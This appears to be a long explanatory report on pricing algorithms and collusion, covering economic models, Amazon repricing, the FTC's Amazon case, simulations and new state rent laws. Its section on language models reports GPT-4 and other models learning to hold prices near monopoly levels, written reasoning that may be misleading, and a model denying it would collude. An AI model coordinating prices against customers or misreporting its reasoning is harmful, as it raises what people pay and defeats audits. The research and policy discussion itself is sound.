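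Suppose first that both sellers set their prices by hand each morning. If both charge $20, they split the customers and each makes a profit of $500 a day. A seller who charges $19 instead gets 80 customers and makes $720 until the next morning, when the other seller cuts too. Undercutting stops raising profit at $12.50, because selling to 80 customers at a profit of $2.50 each earns $200, the same as selling only to the 20 regulars at $20.

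Now one seller installs a program that always charges a cent less than the other seller and reacts within seconds. The slow seller can no longer win the 60 people who compare prices. It sells only to its 20 regulars, earning $100 at a price of $15 or $200 at $20, so it charges $20. The seller with the program charges $19.99 and earns $799, and every customer pays about as much as they would if a single company owned both shops.

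The result depends on regular customers who don't compare prices. If everybody compared prices, the slow seller would sell nothing and would have to leave the market or buy its own pricing program.

Brown and MacKay gave a similar example in *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?*, an article for the Brookings think tank. Their fast seller always undercuts the slow one by $3, and the price rises from a competitive $15 to $20 at the slow seller and $17 at the fast one.

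### Why the slow shop gives up

In Brown and MacKay's model, the fast shop sets whatever price is most profitable given the slow shop's price, rather than a fixed discount. Suppose two shops have no costs and each sells 1 − (its own price) + (its rival's price) units. If they set prices at the same time, each charges 1 and earns 1.

If one shop can answer quickly, its best answer to a price *p* is (1 + *p*)/2, which undercuts any price above 1. The slow shop knows this, so it chooses *p* to maximise

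*p* × (1 − *p* + (1 + *p*)/2) = *p* × (1.5 − 0.5*p*),

which is largest at *p* = 1.5. The fast shop then charges 1.25. The slow shop earns 1.125 and the fast one about 1.56, so both do better than before.

The slow shop still gains from cutting its price, but only until the fast shop reacts. If it cuts to 1.125 while its rival stays at 1.25, it earns about 1.27. Once the rival cuts to 1.06, the slow shop earns only 1.05, less than if it had left its price alone. In a letter to the CMA, MacKay and Brown wrote that slow rivals may "give up" on price competition, and that this is not collusion because the fast shop "has simply outmaneuvered its slower rivals".

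Ezrachi and Stucke had imagined several firms with matching software, but in this model one fast shop is enough to raise prices. If the slow shop becomes able to change its prices as often, prices fall back to 1, so it is better off without faster software, even if the software is free. The German petrol data do not fit this model, because margins in two-station markets did not rise when only one station had adopted the software. Brown and MacKay accepted this and suggested that the higher margins in Germany came from either collusion or a pair of automatic rules that respond to each other.

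They also modelled a pair of such rules. Suppose each shop's program charges 1 plus a third of its rival's price. The only price that satisfies both rules is 1.5, and each shop then earns 1.5, the most they could earn as a single company. If one shop drops its price to 1.2, the other's program responds by charging 1.4, and the first shop then earns 1.44, less than before the cut.

These rules have no memory and contain no punishment. An investigator reading the code would see each shop partly following the other's price, as competing shops do. Harrington defines collusion as a strategy that rewards high prices and punishes cuts, and that definition does not clearly cover these rules. A ban on exact price matching would not apply to them.

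The mathematics behind this result supports almost any pair of prices, including low ones, so it doesn't show that real shops will arrive at the profitable rule. Brown and MacKay simulated firms that tried changes to their rules and kept the ones that raised profits. Most of these firms ended up with prices above the competitive level.

### The estimated price effect

To estimate the effect of the different speeds, Brown and MacKay fitted a model to the five shops' average prices and market shares. They then calculated what the shops would charge if they all set prices at the same time. In the October 2021 version of the paper, the different speeds raise average prices by 5.2% and profits by 9.6%. If the same effect held across these shops' $6 billion in annual online sales of personal care products, it would cost customers about $300 million a year.

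Like the White House in its estimate for rents, Brown and MacKay assumed the mechanism was at work and calculated its effect, without testing whether it was. They had no sales data, so they used Google searches as a proxy for market shares. They also assumed that the fast shops react before the slow ones have sold much. In the data, the extra price changes came over two or three days of a seven-day week, which gives a slow shop more time to profit from a price cut than they assumed, so the 5.2% may be too high.

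The model also explains the pattern of prices less well than it first appears to. In it, E charges 32% more than A, which is close to the real gap, but E would charge 36% more if all the shops set their prices at once. E's higher prices in the model are therefore largely due to who its customers are, rather than to speed. Speed matters more for B, raising its prices by 10%.

Their results on mergers address a question the US agencies had left open in 2017. Brown and MacKay simulated a merger between C and each of the other shops in turn. The merged firm's prices rose by 10.9% on average, compared with 5.6% if all the shops set prices at the same moment. The version they published in 2023 keeps the conclusion that these algorithms can raise prices and make mergers more harmful.

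MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argued in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* that antitrust law cannot solve this problem, because nobody has colluded. Brown and MacKay suggested barring pricing programs from using rivals' prices or limiting how often firms may change prices. Germany's noon rule is a reason for caution about the second idea, though it limits only price increases.

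### Price wars on Amazon

Outside sellers on Amazon's marketplace were setting prices by rules based on rivals' prices before most of the forecasts. Chen, Mislove and Wilson studied such sellers in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace* (2016). The rules can be crude. In 2011 one bookseller's program charged 0.9983 times a rival's price for a book about flies, while the rival's program charged 1.270589 times the first seller's price. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, and the book's price reached nearly $24 million.

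Two programs that undercut each other have the opposite problem. Suppose the slow seller of chargers buys the same software as its rival, and each program keeps resetting its price to a cent below the other's. Brown and MacKay quote one vendor that advertises a reaction within 90 seconds. At that speed, the price would fall from $20 to $12.50 in under 19 hours.

Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* tracked Amazon sellers after they began to use repricing tools. The sellers cut their own prices by about 17%, and the market price fell by about 10%. The software therefore usually lowered prices at first, whereas academics had warned about higher prices.

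But vendors of pricing software don't want their clients to be stuck in price wars. According to Musolff, these vendors developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a client's price to try to get competitors to raise theirs.

In the charger example, one program could jump back to $20 whenever the price reaches $15. The other program, still set to charge a cent less, would follow to $19.99, and the price would slowly fall again. The average price would then be about $17.50. Resetting is least risky for the seller at a quiet hour, as with the night-time price signals the OECD's economists described.

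An undercutting program automatically follows a rival's price up as well as down, whereas the station owners in the desert town had to decide whether to match an increase. In an online appendix, Musolff shows mathematically that a seller facing such a program does better by cycling its price than by holding one low price. If the undercutter's minimum price is low enough, the seller that resets the price in effect chooses the highest and lowest prices in the cycle.

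When a seller adopted resetting in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and the market price both eventually rose by 11.4%. A $20 product that lost 10% when repricing tools arrived and then gained 11.4% from resetting would end up back at about $20. This is only an illustration, since the two estimates may not come from the same products, but it suggests that at least part of the increase reverses an earlier price war.

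This is the best evidence so far for Ezrachi and Stucke's forecast about markets with five or six sellers. The sellers didn't need to talk, and each could choose its own tool. But Musolff's estimate combines all markets with fewer than six competitors, so most of the effect could come from markets with two or three.

Resetting is also still rare, even among products where at least one seller uses a repricing tool. In Musolff's model, the average price over a cycle is the price a single seller would charge. The model also implies that both cycling and prices could rise significantly if the available tools stay the same, but this forecast assumes that many more sellers will discover the strategy.

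In a University of Bologna thesis, Bramante ran a custom-built repricing program against commercial ones on an online marketplace. The commercial programs were often less sophisticated than expected, but even simple ones sometimes behaved collusively. This fits the CMA's view in 2018 that simple, transparent rules were the most likely to produce tacit coordination.

Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, argue that coordination can even help customers. Sellers on Amazon bid against each other for advertising, and if their programs learn to bid less, their costs fall and they can charge less. Zhao and Berman analyzed repeated searches for nearly 2,400 products on Amazon, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn’t Always Drive Prices Higher*. Prices were lower where algorithmic pricing was widespread and shoppers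 considered few options. Price comparisons that ignore advertising may therefore be misleading about how the software affects customers.

### Project Nessie

In September 2023 the FTC sued Amazon, accusing it of illegally maintaining a monopoly. Part of the case concerns a secret algorithm with the internal code name Project Nessie. The lawsuit contains the largest sum that anyone has attributed to competitors' predictable reactions.

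According to the FTC, as quoted in Marianas Variety's *US judge sets October 2026 trial for FTC antitrust suit against Amazon*, Nessie identified products for which Amazon predicted that "other online stores will follow Amazon's price increases". The FTC says that Amazon made more than $1 billion from Nessie.

Suppose Amazon sells a kettle for $20 and another shop matches its price. If Amazon raises its price to $22 and the other shop follows, Amazon keeps its customers and earns $2 more on each kettle. If the other shop stays at $20, Amazon loses sales until it lowers its price again. Amazon can avoid most of that risk if it accurately predicts which shops will follow.

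This is the reverse of Brown and MacKay's mechanism, in which the fast shop waits for the slow one to choose a high price and then undercuts it. In the FTC's account, Amazon raises the price first and its rivals respond predictably. The rivals wouldn't need advanced software, only a rule to match Amazon's price, which they might see as a way to stay competitive.

Amazon says that the FTC has mischaracterised the tool and that the company stopped using it years ago. In asking the court to dismiss the whole suit, Amazon said the FTC had confused "common retail practices" with anticompetitive conduct and had not identified any harm to consumers.

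The FTC challenges only Amazon's conduct and does not allege that the other shops agreed to follow. The case therefore does not depend on whether there was an agreement, the question that decided most of the hotel and rental rulings. One firm acting alone can break monopoly law, and section 5 of the FTC Act, which Ezrachi and Stucke had considered as a remedy, doesn't mention agreements.

Ordinary cartel law allows the station owner in the desert town to raise the posted price and wait for the other stations to follow. The FTC now alleges that Amazon did something similar on a large scale and profited from it. A ruling for the FTC would show that the law can apply to some price leadership by a dominant firm, but it would do little about markets like those Musolff studied, where the sellers are small.

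The $1 billion is the FTC's allegation, and no court has tested it. Even if it is correct, it covers only Amazon's gain and leaves out the extra that customers would have paid at shops that followed Amazon's price increases.

A larger part of the case concerns software that tracks prices for a different purpose. According to Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*, the FTC says that since 2015 Amazon has removed a seller's offer from the Buy Box, a critical path to sales on the site, if it finds the seller's product cheaper elsewhere. A seller that pays lower fees on its own website might charge $18 there and $20 on Amazon. If it would lose the Buy Box by doing so, it may charge $20 in both places. The FTC and the states suing with it say Amazon's pricing rules cost more than $11 billion a year. Amazon says the rules are about customer trust.

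Judge John Chun of the federal court in Seattle let the FTC's suit against Amazon go ahead in 2024 but dismissed some of the states' claims (Feiner 2024, *Judge greenlights FTC's antitrust suit against Amazon*). In March 2025 the court permanently dismissed New Jersey's and Pennsylvania's claims over the alleged price-raising project, according to Law360.

The trial has moved twice, from October 2026 to February 2027 and then to 29 March 2027, the date in MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* (2025). Chun will decide the case without a jury. On 25 November 2026 each side answered the other's main pretrial requests, and replies are due on 23 December. The trial could still be delayed again, because a California judge has called the planned January start of a separate trial against Amazon unrealistic. Amazon and the FTC have argued over whether a delay in California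 should also delay the FTC's trial in Seattle, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*.

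## Self-learning pricing programs in simulations

Most sellers who use repricing software on Amazon choose its rules themselves, even if they don't foresee where the rules will lead, but in the autonomous machine scenario nobody chooses the rule. The US agencies declined to discuss this possibility in 2017 because it seemed too speculative. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, defended their view at a lawyers' conference in 2018. According to Cleary's *Price-Bots, Are R2-D2 and C-3PO Tacitly Colluding?*, Gans argued that AI only makes predictions while collusion takes judgement, so programs could not collude unless somebody had written it into their code.

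In December 2018, Calvano, Calzolari and two other economists released *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*, which described programs that had learned to collude in a simulated market without being programmed to. The final version appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2020, and most later research builds on it.

### How the programs were set up

Each firm in their market used Q-learning, which Ittoo and Petit had expected to break down when several programs learn at once. Each program started with no information about customers or competitors, only a table of scores with a row for each situation and a column for each price.

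The simulation had two firms and 15 possible prices. The situation was the pair of prices that the firms had charged in the previous round, so the program's table had 225 rows, one for each pair, and 3,375 scores, one for each possible price in each row. The program kept no other record of the past, though every earlier round had some effect on the scores.

After each round, a program moves the score of the price it charged part of the way towards the sum of its profit and the discounted best score in the next row. In the main experiment, the score moved 15% of the way (a learning rate of 0.15), and the discount factor was 0.95.

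Because the update counts the next row, a program can learn that a price cut is a mistake. Suppose two programs each earn $32 a round at a high price. Earning that forever is worth 32 ÷ 0.05, or $640. Suppose the score for undercutting is also 640, and one program tries it. It earns $36 in that round, but its rival then cuts its price too, and the best score in the new row is only 610. That makes undercutting worth 36 + 0.95 × 610, or about 615, so the score for undercutting drops from 640 to about 636, below the 640 for keeping the price high.

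The programs at first picked every price at random so that they would try different ones. In the main experiment, the chance of a random price fell to 67% after 100,000 rounds and about 2% after a million.

### What the programs learned

The simulated product costs $1 to supply. With 100 potential customers, two competing firms would charge about $1.47 and earn $22.29 each per round. A single owner of both firms would charge $1.92 and earn $33.75 from each. Calvano and colleagues measured how far the programs moved from the first profit towards the second:

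Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The average gain was between 70% and 90% for all 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed tested. In the main experiment it was 85%, or about $32 per firm.

To find out what kept the price up, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its own price in the next round, and both prices then climbed back to the old level, usually within five to seven rounds. When the starting price was $1.78, the rival cut its price by about 13%, regardless of the size of the original cut. The original cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and reduced that program's long-run profit by 3% to 4%.

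The return to high prices probably has to do with exploration. If the programs punished price cuts forever, one of them would soon try a low price at random and set off a permanent price war.

Two further tests suggest that the programs were responding to the threat of punishment. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor to 0.35, so that later losses hardly mattered, the gain fell to 16%. The gain was also small when the programs had no record of past prices and so could not punish anyone.

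Schwalbe and other sceptics had doubted that more than two firms could collude without communicating. In the simulations, the gain was 64% with three firms and 56% with four. Part of the decline occurred because the table grew to more than 750,000 scores for four firms while exploration stayed the same. More exploration raised the gain with three firms to almost 75%. Calvano and colleagues did not report results for five or six firms, the number in Ezrachi and Stucke's forecast.

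The CMA's economists had pointed out in 2018 that small disturbances made simulated collusion less successful. In simulations by Calvano and colleagues, random changes in demand reduced the gain to 80%, or to 70% if they were larger. The gain was still 71% when one firm's costs were a quarter of the other's. The programs did worst when a firm entered and left the market at random. The gain dropped below 60%, punishments became mild, and undercutting was profitable in a sizeable share of cases. The simulations introduced these complications one at a time, but a real market may have all of them at once.

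The economist Timo Klein found that Q-learning programs can also learn to collude when two sellers take turns setting prices. Each price stays fixed for two rounds, and a program responds only to its rival's current price. Calvano and colleagues doubted that this setup describes online selling, where software can change a price at any moment. They also cited theory and laboratory evidence that having to keep a price fixed makes coordination easier.

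### Too slow for a real shop

The programs needed 850,000 rounds on average to finish learning with settings in the middle of the range. If each round lasted 15 minutes, as with Trod's repricing software, that would take 24 years. Such slow learning also makes it unlikely that German petrol pricing programs learned in this way.

Calvano and colleagues gave two partial answers to the objection that the programs learn too slowly. The programs start earning extra profit long before they finish learning, and a firm could train its program in a simulation before using it. When the researchers tested the second idea by pairing trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, because each program had learned to coordinate with one particular rival. The gain then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, but that could still be more than a year at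 15 minutes a round.

Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel argued in 2022 that this kind of program gave no immediate reason for alarm because training takes too long and costs too much, and because competitors could exploit a firm that used it. But Calvano and colleagues found that even a cleverer rival could exploit the programs very little once they had finished learning. The objection is therefore mainly about whether any firm would accept the training.

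### Do high prices mean collusion?

A program may charge a high price because it has not learned to charge a more profitable one. In 2008 Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak published simulations in which Q-learning programs chose how much to produce. The programs restricted output, which raises prices, but they restricted it even more when they had no memory and gave no weight to future profits. Such programs cannot punish a rival, so their high prices probably came from poor learning.

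Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin made a similar argument about simulated battery traders. They showed that apparent collusion could result from too little exploration.

This explanation does not fit Calvano and colleagues' main results well. The programs' profit gains tended to be largest when they explored a lot. In the main experiment, each program ended up with the best possible response to the other in about half of the sessions, and the average loss from imperfect choices was 0.2%. A mere failure to learn would also not explain why the programs responded to a price cut with lower prices and then raised them again.

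John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that outcomes can change substantially if Q-learning programs are designed to take into account that lower prices attract more customers. These programs can also make inferences about prices they have not tried.

Most other learning methods lead to competitive prices in the toughest kind of market, where every customer buys from the cheapest seller. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, ran seven standard methods against each other for ten million rounds. Prices ended close to cost in 20 of the 21 pairings that did not involve a method called UCB. But when two UCB programs competed, prices stayed 93% of the way from cost to the highest allowed price.

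UCB learns only from its own profits and does not track the rival's price, so it has no strategy for punishing a price cut. By the usual economic definition this is not collusion, but customers would still pay the high price. The high price is likely to last longer when programs do punish price cuts, because no firm then gains by undercutting alone. When a program has learned badly, its firm could earn more by replacing it, if somebody there notices the problem.

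### Language models as sellers

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, avoid the training problem because a firm can direct one with a page of written instructions. Companies including the airlines Delta and Virgin Atlantic have begun to use generative AI to set prices.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 into the same simulated market Calvano and colleagues used. Each run lasted 300 rounds. In every round, each copy received its instructions, the product's cost, and up to 100 rounds of both firms' prices and its own sales and profits. It also received the notes it had written for itself in the previous round. The instructions did not mention collusion or say that the competitor was a program.

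Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both made long-run profit the top priority. The first also included a warning not to undermine profitability, and the second included a statement that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both. Profits came close to the monopoly level with the first, and the average price with the second was $1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices.

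The notes help explain the difference, since those written with the first wording more often included a wish to avoid price wars. To test whether this affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced the notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the next price by about four cents on average, while a sentence about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. The replacement also erased whatever else was in the notes, but the opposite effects of the two sentences suggest that their content mattered.

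The evidence of punishment is weaker than for Q-learning. With the first wording, when one seller cut its price by ten cents, the other cut its own by about one cent, or two cents in total if the first cut lasted. That is too little to deter a price cut, since in this market a seller who drops from $1.80 to $1.70 while its rival moves to $1.78 earns about $34.50 a round instead of $32.70. These averages may understate the response to a sudden large cut, but another experiment also suggests that punishment was weak. When Fish and colleagues gave the two sellers different wordings, the one told about the benefits of lower prices charged less and earned more.

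In 2018 the CMA's economists asked why a firm would keep a program that holds prices high. Here a firm could do better by rewriting a few lines of its program's instructions. But if both firms switched to the second wording, prices would still be well above the competitive level.

In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the first test with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model. The effect was smaller than with GPT-4 but still large, with an average price of $1.79 and an average profit of $27.19. In related work they found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models chose quantities instead of prices in a market with several products, and they divided the market between them.

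### How easily it breaks

Fish and colleagues mostly studied two similar sellers. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested what happens when sellers differ, using a small open model based on DeepSeek-R1. Two identical sellers told to value future profits charged $1.80, or 22% above the competitive price. The gap above the competitive price fell to 10% when one seller was told to care only about the current round, and to 7% when one seller could not see its rival's past prices.

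Pairing the language model with a Q-learning program also prevented stable coordination. Prices ended 2% above the competitive level if the Q-learning program had stopped learning and 8% above if it was still learning. By contrast, pairing a larger and a smaller version of the same language model hardly changed the price. The larger version set a steady price and the smaller gradually followed.

Keppo and colleagues also added sellers, and reported prices 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive level for three, four and five of them. But they compared all these prices with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and more sellers should compete the price down further. Their demand formula implies the following benchmarks:

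| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Price the models charged | Rise above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.47 | $1.92 | $1.80 | 22% |
| 3 | $1.37 | $2.00 | $2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.33 | $2.05 | $1.63 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.31 | $2.10 | $1.51 | 15% |

With five sellers, prices had not settled after 1,000 rounds and might have fallen further. The $1.51 is the lowest of the five final prices. Even so, the five language models had not returned to competition, which is closer to Ezrachi and Stucke's forecast than the reported 3% suggests.

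The results also depend on the model. Keppo and colleagues repeated some tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, running each five times. Two patient sellers charged $2.31 on average, more than a monopolist would. Giving one of them a short horizon lowered the average to $2.00, and hiding the rival's prices from one lowered it to $2.09. Both averages were still above the monopoly price, so differences between sellers protected customers much less than they had with the DeepSeek model.

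GPT-5-mini was also not very good at making money. At $2.31, each seller earns about $24 a round, hardly more than it would under competition. Two sellers told to ignore the future charged $1.05, although $1.47 would have been the sensible price. Some of its high prices may therefore have been mistakes.

Keppo and colleagues tested a simple remedy, telling two patient GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion, and the price fell to $1.04. Each firm would earn about a tenth of its competitive profit at that price, so few firms would choose to give this instruction. Keppo and colleagues also thought regulators could not practically check whether firms were using it.

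### What the model gets to see

The newest experiments, from October 2026, suggest that the information a language model receives matters more than how it expresses its price. Bichler and colleagues compared two ways of using language models in a market where customers all buy from the cheapest seller. In the first, the model received every past price, including its rival's, and set a price each round. Two such sellers kept prices high, although most standard learning methods end near cost in this market. In the second, the model received a summary of its own results and set a price range for the next 25 rounds. Two of these sellers lowered prices to nearly the lowest level.

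Bichler and colleagues then changed these features one at a time in a market with less intense competition. Hiding the rival's price and summarising the history lowered prices the most. Asking for a range of prices instead of a single one made little difference.

Keppo and colleagues saw their result on hidden prices as support for the Justice Department's case against RealPage. But their experiment hid rivals' past prices, which online shoppers can see, while the RealPage settlement limits only private data. If the simulations are a good guide, a seller of ordinary goods online will usually have all the information its program needs in order to collude.

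The model that saw its rival's prices could also lead simple software to raise its prices. Bichler and colleagues paired it with a rule that raised its price one step after each sale and lowered it one step after each round without a sale. From the third round, the model matched the rule's price. Both made sales, so the rule kept raising its price, and by round 21 both had reached the maximum. This was a single run, but it resembles what resetting programs do to undercutting software on Amazon.

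Such sellers can also lose profits to a rival that undercuts them. One standard learning program kept its price just below the model's high price and took 71% of the profits over 300 rounds. The model gave up its high price after about 200 rounds. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning.

### No case so far

As of early December 2026, no competition authority or court appears to have brought or decided a case about programs that learned to collude by themselves. The lawsuits over posters, rents, hotels and petrol all involve an alleged agreement or a shared vendor. In March 2026 the CMA wrote that AI agents could "in theory" learn to coordinate and that researchers had not reached a consensus. It also said it was screening markets for algorithmic collusion.

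American officials have become more concerned since 2017. In a May 2026 speech, which Fish and colleagues quote, Daniel Glad of the Justice Department told companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

Screening can find suspicious prices but can't show why they are high. Calvano and colleagues suggested that authorities could demand the pricing programs and test them in a simulated copy of the market. An investigator could then repeat their experiment, forcing one program to cut its price to see whether the others cut theirs in response and then return to the old level. This approach is similar to Ezrachi and Stucke's collusion incubator and Harrington's tests.

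In their own results, trained programs lost most of their ability to coordinate when they were paired with a new partner, so an investigator who used this method on one firm's program alone might find no sign of coordination. The test would need to include every rival's program as it was when prices were high.

Documents may help in some cases. At the 2018 conference the economist Ai Deng argued that colluding programs are hard to design, so anyone who tried to build one would probably leave records, such as research notes or marketing material. But a firm that only told its program to maximise profit would have no such records.

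A language model does leave a written record in its instructions and notes, but that record may contain little evidence of collusion. In Fish and colleagues' main experiment, only 239 of 88,419 sentences in the sellers' plans mentioned price wars. Bichler and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning can be incomplete or misleading, and that an audit should also cover what information the model receives. Asking the model is no more reliable, since ChatGPT answered no when Fish and colleagues asked whether it would lead a seller to collude.

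Even if investigators proved that two programs had learned to punish price cuts, the firms might not have broken US law, because nobody had agreed to anything. In *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari, Harrington and colleagues warned of "a backdoor through which firms could collude lawfully" and called for a change in policy.

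## New laws on pricing algorithms

Congress has not rewritten federal competition law to deal with pricing software, so US enforcers still apply the rules they called adequate in 2017. But four states and more than a dozen cities and counties have passed their own laws. Consumer Reports' *How U.S. States are Tackling Algorithmic Pricing* counted seven state bills on algorithmic price fixing in 2024 and 33 by July 2025, 26 of them about rents.

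The passage of new laws is weak evidence that the old law fell short, because legislators can pass popular laws that only restate older ones. A better test is whether the new laws ban anything that used to be legal, or could allow a case to succeed that would have failed before.

### California's AB 325

AB 325 amended the Cartwright Act, California's 1907 competition law, effective 1 January 2026. Unlike the other state laws, it applies to every industry.

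According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 325* (2025), the law defines a common pricing algorithm as any methodology, used by two or more persons, that uses competitors' data to recommend, set or "otherwise influence" a price or a commercial term such as availability. The data can be public. The methodology doesn't have to be software, so a formula that Ohlhausen's hypothetical Bob gave to several hotels might qualify.

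The first of the law's two bans covers using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy that already violates the Cartwright Act. This ban adds little because, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *AB 325 (Aguiar-Curry)* (2025), acknowledged, the act already covered conspiracies carried out through an algorithm.

The second ban makes it illegal to use or distribute a common pricing algorithm while coercing someone to adopt the price it recommends. The algorithm must have at least two users, but a plaintiff would not have to prove that they agreed on anything with each other. A vendor could break the law by coercing a single hotel.

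The law does not define coercion. The committee took it to mean imposing negative consequences on someone who refuses the price, such as a financial penalty, a hidden listing or an unfavorable change to the algorithm. RealPage's practice of referring disagreements to a property manager's boss might not count as coercion. A stronger example comes from Arizona's lawsuit, which alleges that landlords who departed from the recommendations too often risked losing access to the system, according to the Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter* (2025). The ban would probably not have helped the Las Vegas hotel guests, who had not shown that the hotels had to accept Cendyn's prices.

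AB 325 also changed what a plaintiff must say to start a case. Suppose six petrol stations buy the same program and their prices rise together. Under a 2007 Supreme Court ruling, drivers suing in federal court must also allege facts that point to an agreement, because each station may have acted independently. Under AB 325, a complaint must still make an agreement plausible but need not include facts that tend to exclude independent action. The rule covers every conspiracy claim under the Cartwright Act, including those that don't involve software. It is an open question whether federal courts will apply it to California claims, according to Morgan Lewis' *California's Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026).

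Plaintiffs who get past the first stage can see documents and source code, which matters when nobody outside the vendor knows what the program does. But they still have to prove the agreement. The Californian renters who sued Yardi got this access under the old rule, then lost because of what the source code showed.

### Did California fill a gap?

Lawyers disagree about how much AB 325 changed. Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith, in *AB 325 and SB 763*, describe the change as "same prohibited conduct, new lower pleading standard". Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* (2025) also doubts that the law extends the range of violations in practice. Morgan Lewis, by contrast, considers coercion a new basis for liability.

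Business groups that opposed the bill, including the California Chamber of Commerce, said that coercion "is not an antitrust concept" and that they knew of no vendor accused of it. But the committee cited a 1982 California decision that a supplier who coerces its dealers can form an illegal combination with them. If that is the law, plaintiffs might have won on this point without the ban on coercion, which mostly saves them from having to argue it.

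Even the pleading rule arguably restates existing law. California courts already assumed that a plaintiff's factual claims were true and read complaints generously, and the committee presented the rule as a way to keep out the stricter federal standard.

Both sides argued, when it suited them, that the bill restated existing law and that it changed it. The bill's sponsors said that price fixing by software was already clearly illegal, but also that the bill would close loopholes. Its opponents said that existing law already imposed significant liability, but also that the bill would discourage firms from using pricing software. On balance, the bans are better read as restating existing law. The sponsors were more convincing when they complained that cases were too hard to bring.

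California also considered a broader bill, SB 295, which would have banned any pricing algorithm that used competitor data or had learned from it. The ban would have covered the predictable agent, since a program cannot match a rival's price without knowing it. It would also have covered ordinary price matching, much of which helps customers. Legislators passed only AB 325 from a range of 2025 bills on algorithmic pricing, according to Pluribus News' *Growing concern over AI-driven pricing prompts state action* (2025), although they also raised the Cartwright Act's general penalties.

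### New York's ban

New York's law covers only rents, but it changes much more. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), software performs a "coordinating function" if it does three things:

1. It collects past or current rents, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords.
2. It processes them, which includes training an algorithm on them.
3. It recommends rents, occupancy levels or other lease terms to a landlord.

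New York's law bars vendors from knowingly or recklessly helping landlords agree not to compete, including by operating or licensing software that recommends rents. It treats a landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents on the software's recommendations as having made an unlawful agreement. The law thus settles whether such landlords agreed on anything, which the renters suing RealPage and Yardi had to argue about.

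New York's ban does not distinguish between public and private data. Morgan Lewis' *New York Bans Algorithmic Rent-Setting Tools, Signaling Heightened State Antitrust Enforcement* (2025) notes that even old, public rents could in theory fall under it. Yardi won in California because its Revenue IQ software did not use one client's data to price another's flats, but the software would probably be illegal in New York, since it recommended rents partly from those of comparable buildings. The federal settlement lets RealPage train models on private data at least a year old, but New York's ban covers such data too.

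New York's ban filled a gap. Calder-Wang and Kim's work offers some support for a ban this broad, because LRO, which did not pool private data, affected rents at least as much as YieldStar did. But the ban may also stop software from lowering rents in a recession, as such software did in 2009.

### RealPage's free-speech challenge

RealPage sued in November 2025, before the law took effect. In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), the company described the law as a ban on giving and receiving advice about rents. It argued that the ban violated its right to free speech and that existing antitrust law could not justify it. The state's attorney general replied that the law regulates anticompetitive conduct and that landlords' use of the recommendations creates a hub-and-spoke arrangement, according to MLex's *New York AG files reply supporting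 dismissal of RealPage's challenge* (2026).

The lawsuit gave the state a reason to argue that its law only restated competition law, and RealPage a reason to argue that the law went beyond it.

On 29 September 2026, Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked the provision on landlords. Devlin's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* (2026) explains that the court treated the recommendations as commercial speech even though software generates them. A law that restricts commercial speech must reasonably fit its goals, and the court thought RealPage would probably show that this provision did not. The court called the decision a "close call", and Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that the judge considered the company only "marginally" likely to win.

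In October the state asked the judge to reconsider, and RealPage opposed the request. As of early December 2026, the judge appears not to have ruled on it. The order does not seem to affect the provision on vendors.

Ohlhausen's advice to replace "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob" supports RealPage's position here. Few people would want a law against Bob reading public advertisements and telling a landlord what to charge. A law that covered only private data would be closer to the old rules on competitors exchanging secrets and might be easier to defend, though no court appears to have decided that.

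### Cities and other states

San Francisco's ban on rent-setting algorithms took effect in October 2024, and Morgan Lewis lists 13 more local bans, from San Diego to Jersey City. The last, in Rockville, Maryland, starts in January 2027. The bans' definitions vary, but many cover software that uses competitors' nonpublic data.

The new laws mainly affect how easy a case is to win and how much it costs the landlord. In San Francisco, each flat and each month may count as a separate violation, with a penalty of up to $1,000. A landlord who used banned software for a year in a 200-flat building could owe up to $2.4 million. Based on Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate of $25 per flat per month, the extra rent from such a building would be about $60,000 a year. Tenants in Philadelphia can choose between $2,000 per violation and three times their actual losses.

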